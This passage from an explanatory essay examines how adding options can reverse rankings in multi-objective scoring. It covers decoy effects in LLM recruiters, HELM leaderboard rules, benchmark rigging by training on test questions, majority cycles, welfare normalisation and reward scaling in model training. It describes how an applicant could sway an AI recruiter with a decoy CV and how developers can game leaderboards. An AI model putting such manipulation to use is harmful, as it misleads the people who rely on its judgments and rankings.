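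*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) tested for the effect in GPT-3.5 and a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which acted as recruiters for six jobs. For a nursing post, the prompt called clinical decision-making and patient care equally important. Candidate A had three years' experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and candidate B had six and three. The decoy had two and five, so it was worse than A on both skills but better than B on patient care.

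Valkanova and Yordanov averaged their results over every order of the candidates. Adding the decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose A's counterpart in all six jobs, and GPT-4 Turbo in five. GPT-4 Turbo also showed the effect in the sixth, mechanical engineer, when they gave the decoy a different qualification. A decoy that both candidates dominated made little difference. The effect persisted when the prompt warned against it, so an applicant could gain by also submitting a slightly worse CV.

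This result violates regularity, a weaker requirement than IIA. Under regularity, adding an option must not make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Luce's rule and elimination by aspects both satisfy this requirement, so neither can explain why a candidate's chances rise when a competitor is added.

Other tests produced only partly similar results. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) used products that differed in price and quality, and its scores for the effect of an expensive decoy ranged from −0.18 to 0.24. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, found the attraction effect in several GPT models, including when the models offered suggestions instead of decisions, but found the opposite effect, repulsion, in other cases. The models in the 2023 and 2024 tests are now old, so their results are weak evidence of how often decoys change the choices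 of the best current agents.

### How counting ranks produces the decoy effect

The scoring rules from earlier cases also favour candidate A when the decoy is added. A and B tie under both range normalisation and average win rate when they are the only candidates. Adding the decoy puts A ahead by 1.25 to 1.00 under range normalisation, because it widens the range for clinical decision-making and so shrinks B's lead there. A also leads by 0.75 to 0.50 in average win rate, because the decoy falls between A and B on patient care. Adding up years of experience instead would leave A and B tied at nine.

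Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, prove a general version for a chooser who scores options with a weighted Borda count. On each attribute, the lowest-ranked option gets one point, the next gets two, and so on. The chooser multiplies these points by the attention given to that attribute and adds the results across attributes. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to its total, with some probability left for choosing nothing.

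Suppose x ranks above y on the first attribute, which gets attention a, and y ranks above x on the second, which gets attention b. Their totals are 2a + b for x and a + 2b for y, so y leads if b is larger than a. Adding a decoy z that ranks between x and y on the first attribute and last on the second changes the totals to 3a + 2b for x and a + 3b for y, so x leads if a is more than half of b. The order reverses when a is between b/2 and b. For example, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.9, dividing the totals by 6 without the decoy and by 12 with it gives x a score of 0.35 to y's 0.40 without the decoy, and 0.300 to y's 0.275 with it.

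The attention to each attribute stays the same throughout, so the effect can occur without confusion or a change of mind. An agent that responds to which product is cheaper but not to the size of the price difference meets some of the conditions for the effect, though Cherep and colleagues did not test whether their agents count ranks in this way.

The theory does not fully account for the language models' choices. In the example, x overtakes y even though the probability of choosing x falls from 0.35 to 0.30, and under the formula this probability falls for any values of a and b. But the recruiting models became more likely to choose the candidate that dominated the decoy. Counting ranks could produce that increase if the chooser always took the option with the highest total, instead of choosing in proportion to the totals.

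Basu Mallik and colleagues also prove that their rule cannot produce the compromise effect, in which people favour an option because it lies between two extremes. If z ranks second on both attributes, its total is 2a + 2b, while the extremes get 3a + b and a + 3b. It beats the first only if b exceeds a and the second only if a exceeds b, so it cannot beat both. Yet GPT-4 Turbo showed strong signs of this effect. When the third candidate had one year of the first skill and eight of the second, the model became more likely to choose the candidate with three and six, although counting ranks with equal attention would leave all three tied.

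## The HELM leaderboard and the average win rate

People also have to choose between AI models. A developer with several trained versions of a model must pick one to train further or release, and a customer must pick a model to use. Benchmarks test many models on mathematics, law, translation and other subjects, and a model rarely comes first on every test. Each test is then an objective, and the result depends on the rule that combines the scores.

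A high leaderboard rank attracts customers, so developers have a reason to aim at the ranking itself. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) audited Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, using data on 2 million votes and 243 models. It found that the conduct of a few providers, and site policies that favoured them, had encouraged gaming the leaderboard at the expense of real progress.

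### Why HELM changed its rule

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched its benchmark HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, in November 2022. A year later, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) presented a smaller version that compared 31 models. Its tests were scored in different units. Some counted exact answers, for example, while the translation test used BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Liang and colleagues considered averaging these scores "dubious semantically", although an average would have been easy to understand. HELM Lite therefore ranked models by average win rate, which HELM calls the mean win rate, as the original HELM had. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that a model's win rate can't be interpreted on its own, because it depends on all the models in the comparison.

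In March 2025, Stanford CRFM's new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, replaced the average win rate with the mean score. CRFM explained that the average win rate depends on which models are on the list and that tiny differences in test scores can change a model's rank. Unlike units had also become less of a problem. Four of the five new tests measured the share of correct answers or correctly followed instructions. The fifth, WildBench, used marks from 1 to 10, which CRFM rescaled to 0–1 using fixed bounds. CRFM's later leaderboards for long documents and for Arabic also use the mean score. HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

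### How a fourth model can reverse the first two

Suppose a leaderboard lists models A, B and C with percentage scores in mathematics and coding, and then adds model D. Ties count as half a win.

| Model | Mathematics, coding | Average win rate without D | Average win rate with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 60 | (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625 | (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.750 |
| B | 70, 75 | (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.750 | (0.333 + 1) / 2 = 0.667 |
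| C | 40, 60 | (0 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.125 | (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.250 |
| D | 75, 50 | | (0.667 + 0) / 2 = 0.333 |

Adding D moves A ahead of B, although D is worse than A on both tests. D's mathematics score lies between A's and B's, so B now beats only one of its three rivals in mathematics, while A still beats every other model. If D is a weaker version of A, the developer of both can move A into first place by listing D. The mean scores, 70 for A and 72.5 for B, don't depend on D.

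The example relies on the tie between A and C in coding. With two equally weighted tests and no tied scores, adding one model can at most create or break a tie between A and B in average win rate, but with four tests it can reverse their order.

CRFM's published results for long documents cover 11 models and five tests, and they show how much the choice of rule matters on real data. The win rates below are calculated from those results.

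| Model | Mean score | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 0.70 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 0.72 |

GPT-4.1 comes first either way, but GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick swap second and fifth place. Maverick leads Gemini 2.0 Flash in average win rate only because the leaderboard includes Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which finishes well behind both. Without Flash Lite, Maverick and Flash would tie at 0.69.

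The same data illustrate CRFM's other complaint. On one test, in which a model must find a particular item in a long conversation, GPT-4.1, Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash score 0.214, 0.215 and 0.216. If GPT-4.1 scored 0.003 higher, it would also beat the other two. Palmyra X5 leads the test with 0.256 and could score 0.03 lower without losing any wins.

The mean score avoids both problems, but it gives more influence to tests on which the models' scores differ widely. On the test of summarising novels, the best and worst of the 11 models are only 0.066 apart, which is less than GPT-4.1 mini's lead of 0.09 over Maverick on one question-answering test. The summarising test therefore hardly affects the ranking. On HELM Capabilities, Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674, although other models led on four of the five tests. Stanford CRFM attributes Gemini's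 position mainly to its high score on the fifth, a test of olympiad mathematics.

### How strongly rankings react to added models

In 2024 Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt used Arrow's theorem to study benchmarks with many tests, and found a trade-off between diversity and stability. The more the tests disagree about the order of the models, the more the overall ranking reacts to irrelevant changes. The formula for the average win rate suggests why. If every test ranked the models in the same order, all but one of the tests would be redundant, but a new model could not reverse A and B, because it would fall between them either on all the tests or on none.

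Gordienko and colleagues looked for reversals in HELM's results on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. For each subject, they took the 15 most accurate models with complete data and averaged each model's ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity, which gives the same order as the average win rate. They then added one more model and found reversals among the original models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

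In world history, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 other models, but it was faster than Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Opus's rank on speed but not GPT-3.5's. More accurate models are often slower, so reversals are harder to avoid here than on a leaderboard that only measures accuracy. The count also doesn't show how often a typical new model would cause a reversal.

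### Training a model on the tests

A developer can also climb a leaderboard by including the test questions in a model's training data. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (May 2026) calculated how many tests a developer would need to train each model on to bring it to the top. They assumed that training on a test raises the model's score on that test to 100 per cent and changes nothing else.

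The MMLU results come from HELM and cover 22 models and 57 subjects. The results for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, come from another leaderboard with 4,507 models. The table gives the median number of tests needed to reach the top, and the number of models that could do so with five or fewer.

| Rule | Median, MMLU | Median, BIG-Bench Hard | Five tests or fewer, MMLU | Five tests or fewer, BIG-Bench Hard |
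|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) | 3 (14%) | 44 (0.98%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) | 2 (9%) | 47 (1.04%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) | 1 (5%) | 15 (0.33%) |
| Average win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) | 1 (5%) | 22 (0.49%) |

The average win rate is the hardest rule to manipulate for a typical model, because winning a test by a wide margin counts no more than winning it narrowly. Suppose 21 models take the same tests. The leader scores 70 per cent on each test and always comes first, while the target scores 50 per cent and always comes eleventh. Under the mean, the target trails by 20 points per test, and training on a test raises its score there by 50 points, so its developer can catch the leader by training on 40 per cent of the tests. Under the average win rate, the target starts at 0.5 and the leader at 1. Training on a test raises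 the target's win rate there by 0.5 and lowers the leader's by only 0.05, so the developer must train on 91 per cent of the tests.

The advantage is less clear for models already near the top, whose developers have the best chance of succeeding. On BIG-Bench Hard, 22 models could take first place with five tests or fewer under the average win rate, compared with 44 under the mean and 15 under pairwise majority. The MMLU counts are too small to be conclusive, and they include the model that is already first and needs no extra training.

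Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of tests is NP-hard under the average win rate, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, since they found exact solutions for both benchmarks with standard software.

The study's assumptions favour the developer, because training on leaked questions may in reality raise a score only partly and can make a model worse at other tasks. The study also keeps the list of models fixed, so it does not count the easier trick of listing a weaker version of one's own model. HELM's rule change ended that trick but made training on the tests more rewarding. The size of that increase is uncertain for HELM Capabilities, because its five tests are very different from the 57 subjects of MMLU.

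### When test results have enough structure

Pairwise majority voting keeps other models from affecting how two models rank against each other, but it can produce a cycle. On MMLU's formal logic questions, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles of this kind in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

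They argued in *Beyond Arrow*, first published in February 2026, that benchmarks can often escape Arrow's theorem, because their measures are related and many combinations of rankings never occur. They identify three conditions, any one of which is enough for pairwise majority to give a proper ranking and satisfy IIA:

- Single-peaked rankings: the models fit along a line, as described earlier, and each measure's ranking falls away on both sides of its favourite.
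- Group-separable rankings: any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each measure ranks one whole group above the other. The measures may disagree about which group is better.
- Near-consensus: any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models.

The first two conditions also require an odd number of measures. MMLU's questions on human ageing give an example of the first condition. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 is the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 is the fastest, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gives the shortest answers. The June version comes second on both accuracy and speed, so the three models fit on a line with it in the middle. It beats each of the others on two of the three measures, and adding another model could not change those two results.

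Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models with 42 combinations of measures, giving 3,486 settings. At least one condition held for all 57 subjects in 46.5 per cent of the settings. Single-peakedness held for all subjects in 40.9 per cent, group separability in 34.7 per cent and near-consensus in 13.2 per cent. The next table shows the share of individual subject rankings that met each condition for combinations of three measures.

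| Measures | Single-peaked | Group-separable | No majority cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100.00% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The conditions hold most often when the measures conflict least. The accuracy measures differ only in how much extra text or variation in formatting they allow, so they rank the models almost identically. When two of the three measures are accuracy measures, they outvote efficiency on nearly every pair of models, and the majority ranking is almost the same as the accuracy ranking. The last row is the best guide to a choice between competing objectives, and about one in five of its rankings contains a cycle.

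These figures also come from small comparisons. Sixty of the 83 sets contained only three to five models, and the conditions held less often in larger sets. On OpenML, a different collection of benchmark data, only four of 80 datasets met any of the conditions. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, for a proper majority ranking, and 40 of the 80 datasets still produced one. On another 21, one model beat all the others despite a cycle among the lower-ranked models. For the remaining 19, Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside it. This produced a shortlist for 18 of them.

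Adding a model to a majority ranking cannot reverse the order of A and B, but it can create a cycle, which leaves the benchmark without a complete ranking. The guarantee against reversal applies only within one subject. Combining the rankings from all 57 subjects requires a second rule, which the theorems do not cover.

Pairwise majority also doesn't fix the problem CRFM raised, that small differences in scores can change ranks, because, like the average win rate, it ignores the size of a win. Gordienko and colleagues recalculated accuracy, speed and brevity on random resamples of the MMLU questions. Where the original ranking had no cycle, its winner still beat every other model in 87.1 per cent of the resamples on average, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6 per cent.

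## When dependence on the options can be defended, and how to remove it

In most of these cases, it seems wrong for a third option to reverse the order of two others. But when objectives have no common unit, comparisons with other options may be the only evidence of how much a difference matters. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, use road traffic as an example where there is a common unit. Every driver's loss is in minutes, so total driving time is a natural measure. There is no such unit when people share out objects without money.

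### Relative utilitarianism

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, argue that to know that Ann prefers x to y more strongly than Ben prefers y to x, we also need to know how both of them compare x and y with other options. They conclude that if comparisons between people rest only on such preferences, "the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives must be violated".

Lotteries can measure strength of preference. Suppose Ann is indifferent between x and a lottery that gives her a 70 per cent chance of her best option and a 30 per cent chance of her worst. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), x then has a utility of 0.7. If y has a utility of 0.6, Ann's preference for x over y is a tenth as strong as her preference for her best option over her worst. Relative utilitarianism puts everyone's utilities on this scale and adds them up, which is range normalisation with people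 in place of objectives.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simple derivation. They start from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If everyone, including a social planner, follows the axioms of expected-utility theory, and the planner is indifferent whenever everyone else is, the planner must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem leaves the weights open, and even allows negative ones. Börgers and Choo rule those out by requiring the planner to respect unanimous preferences, and then add three conditions:

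- Separability: how the planner trades off two people's interests depends only on those two people's preferences.
- Invariance: redundant options do not affect this trade-off. An option is redundant if there is a single lottery over the other options that everyone finds exactly as good.
- Anonymity: the planner treats everyone alike.

Separability and invariance together make each person's weight constant, and anonymity makes the weights equal. The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. Dhillon and Mertens used a weak monotonicity condition and a continuity condition in place of separability. They explain that the main requirement they removed from IIA is that strength of preference make no difference.

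### Which other options should count

Range normalisation can still give a terrible answer if the option set is too small. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, discuss an example with five children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If x and y are the only options, range normalisation gives a score of 1 to each child's preferred option and 0 to the other, so x wins by 4 to 1.

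To compare the toys with a child's life, Peitler and Schlag add outcomes that are possible but not available, in which one of the other four children dies instead. Each child's scale then runs from dying to living with 1,001 toys. If one toy is worth a thousandth of that range, y wins by about 5 to 4.

They call an option "comparable" to a set if each person's utility for it lies between that person's lowest and highest utilities for the options in the set, and they require that comparable options not affect the order of the rest. If we treat the scores of the delivery routes as utilities, route E (70, 50) is comparable to A, B and C, so it must not affect their order, but route D (5, 0) may because it is not comparable to them. Range normalisation meets this condition, but standard-deviation normalisation and the average win rate do not. The condition covers more options than redundancy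 does. For example, it covers E, which is not redundant because no lottery over A, B and C has an average speed of 70 and an average safety score of 50.

Peitler and Schlag use this condition, expected-utility axioms, anonymity and respect for unanimity to derive two rules. The planner must scale each person's utility over the options on offer if only those options may count, and over all possible options if the ranking must not depend on what is on offer.

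The rules can rank the same policies differently. In one of their examples, a monopolist either charges students $20 and adults $35, or charges everyone $30. Separate prices give students a benefit of $10,000 and adults $61,250, while a single price gives students $2,500 and adults $80,000. Scaling over only these two policies produces a tie if the groups are equally large. Scaling over all possible prices, from the cost of production upwards, gives separate prices 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 and the single price 0.06 + 0.33 = 0.39. Adding the dollar amounts favours the single price.

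Peitler and Schlag recommend scaling over the available options in bargaining, where the set contains only outcomes that nobody would reject. For public policy, they recommend scaling over all possible options, and they warn that a planner who may choose the context freely can justify almost any decision. Their example of the sick child supports the wider scale, which would not change if a new option like D were added. So the best argument for letting context matter does not justify recomputing the scale from whichever options are present.

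In 1951, Arrow called scaling from 0 to 1 "extremely unsatisfactory" because dominated options can affect the result. Gonczarowski and Segev avoid this by using each person's range over only the undominated options. Among the delivery routes, only A and B are undominated, so they tie whether or not C and D are listed. But adding a very fast, very unsafe route scoring (150, 0) breaks the tie, because that route is also undominated. It widens the ranges to 90 for speed and 80 for safety, which puts A ahead by 0.083.

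### Options that carry information

Sometimes a reversal is reasonable because another available option changes what a choice means or what we know about it. Peitler and Schlag cite an example from Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest takes nothing if the fruit basket holds one apple, but takes an apple if it holds two. Taking the last apple and taking one of two are different acts. If the guest counts "leaves none for the others" as an objective, each act gets its own score and no reversal remains.

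A new option can also be evidence about what the scores mean. Suppose the planner does not know how the inspector uses the safety scale. D's score of 0 shows that the inspector gives very low scores to very bad routes, so the 20 points between A and B may matter less than the planner thought. The planner should then revise the value of a safety point and keep the revised value even if D drops out, because D's score still shows how the inspector uses the scale. Range normalisation returns to the old value as soon as D drops out, so its adjustment is not an update on evidence.

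### Fixed bounds and the weights that go with them

Nash voting, maximal lotteries and separate yes/no questions each suit a particular kind of system. Fixed bounds work for any weighted sum. Let L_k and U_k be the lower and upper bounds on objective k, w_k its weight, and a_k and b_k the scores of options a and b. Then

total of a − total of b = sum of w_k · [(a_k − L_k) − (b_k − L_k)] / (U_k − L_k)

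= sum of w_k · (a_k − b_k) / (U_k − L_k).

No other option appears in this expression, so none can change the order of a and b as long as the weights and bounds stay the same.

Bounds can come from the limits of a scale, such as 0 and 100 on a test, or from what is possible, as in the pricing example. They can also come from past data or from levels the decision-maker considers unacceptable and fully satisfactory. Past data go out of date, as UNDP found with the Human Development Index.

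When a score falls outside the bounds, the analyst has three choices:

- Let the normalised score go below 0 or above 1. This keeps the exchange rate between objectives, though totals may look odd.
- Cap the score at the bound. The order of two options still does not depend on a third, but differences beyond the bound disappear. If both scales run from 0 to 80, A leads B by 0.125 without a cap. Capping A's speed at 80 produces a tie.
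- Move the bound. This changes the exchange rate unless the analyst also multiplies the objective's weight by the new range divided by the old one, much as in the corrected version of AHP.

Weights must therefore refer to the bounds, and swing weighting is a standard way to obtain them. The decision-maker imagines an option at the lower bound on every objective and says which objective they would most like to raise to its upper bound. That improvement, or "swing", gets 100 points. They rate the other swings against it, and the analyst divides each rating by the sum of the ratings to get the weights.

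Suppose both scales run from 0 to 100, and the planner rates both swings at 100. The weights are then 0.5 each, and A leads B by 0.5 × 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.05. If the analyst narrows the safety bounds to 40 and 80 but keeps the weights, B leads by 0.10. A planner who values every safety point equally would rate the shorter safety swing at 40, not 100. The weights would then be 0.714 and, for safety, 0.286, and A would lead by 0.07.

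The cost, as with the corrected weights in AHP, is that somebody has to judge specific trade-offs.

### Multiplying scores

A weighted product, the rule behind the multiplicative version of AHP, avoids the need for upper bounds. The ratio of A's total to B's is

(90/60)^0.5 × (60/80)^0.5 = 1.06

with equal weights, so A beats B whatever else is on the list. Changing km/h to miles per hour multiplies every route's total by the same number, which cancels out in the ratio.

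Changing the zero point changes the ratio. If the inspector subtracted 40 from every safety score, A would have 20 and B 40, and the ratio would fall to 0.87. Subtracting more than 20 points puts B ahead. A product therefore suits quantities with a meaningful zero, such as distance or income, better than points with an arbitrary zero.

A zero on any objective makes the product zero, as in the Human Development Index. The routes scoring (150, 0) and (5, 0) would tie, although one is 30 times as fast. Edalatpanah designed the PEJWAK rule partly to avoid this, but its scores still need normalising first.

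Hall and colleagues show when multiplying gains is a good way to rank plans, using the example of solar panels that a grid operator must sometimes partly switch off. If the operator knows what each lost unit of power costs each owner, it can minimise the total cost. If it knows only that each owner's cost is proportional to the power lost, it can choose the plan with the largest product of the owners' gains over a complete shutdown. The unknown cost rates multiply every plan's product by the same number, so they do not affect the ranking. If the operator can tell only who is worse off, Hall and colleagues recommend minimising the worst-off owner's loss.

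Multiplying gains also conflicts with expected-utility theory, as Peitler and Schlag prove for the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose one option gives two people gains of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. Both products are zero, but a coin toss between the options gives each person an expected gain of 0.5, and the product of those expected gains is 0.25. The rule therefore ranks the toss above either of its possible results. That may be fair, but a system that plans under uncertainty then needs a rule for whether to multiply before or after averaging.

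### Fixed scales in training

A developer training a language model on several rewards can fix the exchange rate by measuring each reward's standard deviation on answers from the original model, or on a fixed data set, and using those numbers throughout training. In the earlier example, where the original model writes answers A, B, C and D equally often, A would then stay ahead of B even after the model stopped writing D.

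Freezing the standard deviations also stops an easy reward from gaining weight as the model learns to earn it. Suppose half of the original model's answers are correct and half follow the required format. Both rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, so a stated weight of 1 becomes an effective weight of 2. Once 99 per cent of answers follow the format, recomputing the standard deviations would raise the format reward's effective weight to about 10, while freezing them keeps it at 2.

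But frozen statistics can become inaccurate as the model drifts away from the reference. If only 1 per cent of the original answers followed the format, the format reward would have an effective weight of about 10. It would keep that weight even after half the answers followed the format, although recomputing the statistics would then lower it to 2. Following the format would still count five times as much as being correct. A reward that never varied in the reference answers has a standard deviation of zero, so this method cannot scale it. The developer can update the statistics at set times, but each update may reverse the order of some answers.

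If the ranges are known, the developer doesn't need a reference model. This approach suits rewards that a program computes, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A learned reward model's scores usually have no natural limits, so the developer must estimate a range.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, compared known ranges with scores computed from the current batch. They trained a language model to follow weights stated in the prompt, such as 80 per cent harmless and 20 per cent helpful. During training, another part of the algorithm looked for the weights on which the model did worst, so that the model could be trained on them more. It did this by comparing each answer's rewards with those of the seven other answers in its batch, using a smoothed version of the average win rate. When they replaced this comparison with range normalisation over known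 ranges, the trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness, and between humour and helpfulness, were similar when averaged over five runs.

This result provides little evidence about how to scale the rewards that a model learns from, because in both versions the scaling affected only which weights the model practised. The model learned from the weighted sum of raw rewards. Lee and colleagues also tried an earlier method that rescales the training rewards using known ranges. In their setup, the resulting models barely responded to the stated weights, probably because the base model was hard to steer.

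### Leaving the trade-off open

A system can also report the undominated options and let people choose. Whether one option dominates another depends only on those two, so a new option can remove another from the list only by dominating it.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a simulation of hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. The researchers recorded deaths, regional differences in access, transport distances and how ill the recipients were. They reported which policies were undominated and left the choice to policymakers. One candidate policy ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Once policymakers choose such a rule, a program can apply it to every liver, and the presence of a third patient can't reverse the order of two others.

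But the list may be long. Among the twelve countries from the Human Development Index, neither country dominated the other in 64 of the 66 pairs. Wang adds that the list does not show which choices are hard. Two undominated options may be equally good, or they may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. A small improvement to one option can distinguish these cases. If a planner has no preference between A and B, and still has none after A becomes 1 km/h faster, the routes were not equally good.

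Asking a person each time is often impractical. A self-driving car chooses a new trajectory at every time step, so its engineers set the weights in advance using test scenarios. Wang argues that human oversight of individual choices is not enough in many such settings.

Users of Lee and colleagues' model choose the weights themselves. Training it took 9 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 102 hours for eleven separate models with different weights. But the meaning of "50 per cent helpful" still depends on the raw units of the reward models' scores, so doubling the helpfulness scores before training would change how the model learned to respond to that instruction.

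### How to test a scoring rule

Whichever rule a developer chooses, a simple test can show how much it depends on the option set:

1. Record the ranking and the totals for the original options.
2. Add extreme options, including one that is worst on everything and one that is best on a single objective but very bad on the rest. Use the most extreme scores that could really occur.
3. Add an option that falls between two close rivals on one objective and below both on the others.
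4. Add an exact copy and a slightly worse copy of each option.
5. Restore the original set and delete each option in turn.
6. After every change, compare each remaining pair of original options and count the reversals. Count new or broken ties and changes of winner separately.

Each addition should start from the original set, and the program should recompute everything it normally would, including any weights it derives from the data.

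The next table shows whether A or B ranks higher in a short version of the test, applied to the delivery routes with equal weights. C always ranks last because A and B both dominate it.

| Rule | A, B, C | Add (5, 0) | Add (150, 0) | Add (70, 50) | Add (59, 79), near-copy of B | Delete C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range normalisation | B | A | B | B | B | tie |
| Standard-deviation normalisation | B | A | B | B | B | tie |
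| Division by the maximum | A | A | B | A | A | A |
| Division by the sum | A | A | B | A | A | A |
| Average win rate | tie | tie | tie | A | B | tie |
| Fixed bounds, 0 to 100 | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Weighted product | A | A | A | A | A | A |

No single added option reveals option-set dependence in every rule. A tester who added only the route that is worst on every objective would find no fault with division by the maximum, division by the sum or the average win rate.

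If the system gives different answers to identical requests, the tester should also repeat the unchanged set several times, as Rajput and colleagues did with Jev, to see how many reversals occur by chance. Finding no reversals does not prove that a rule is safe, because an untested option might still cause one. The formula is better evidence, because if a program can compute each option's total without reading the other options' scores, a third option cannot reverse the order of two others.
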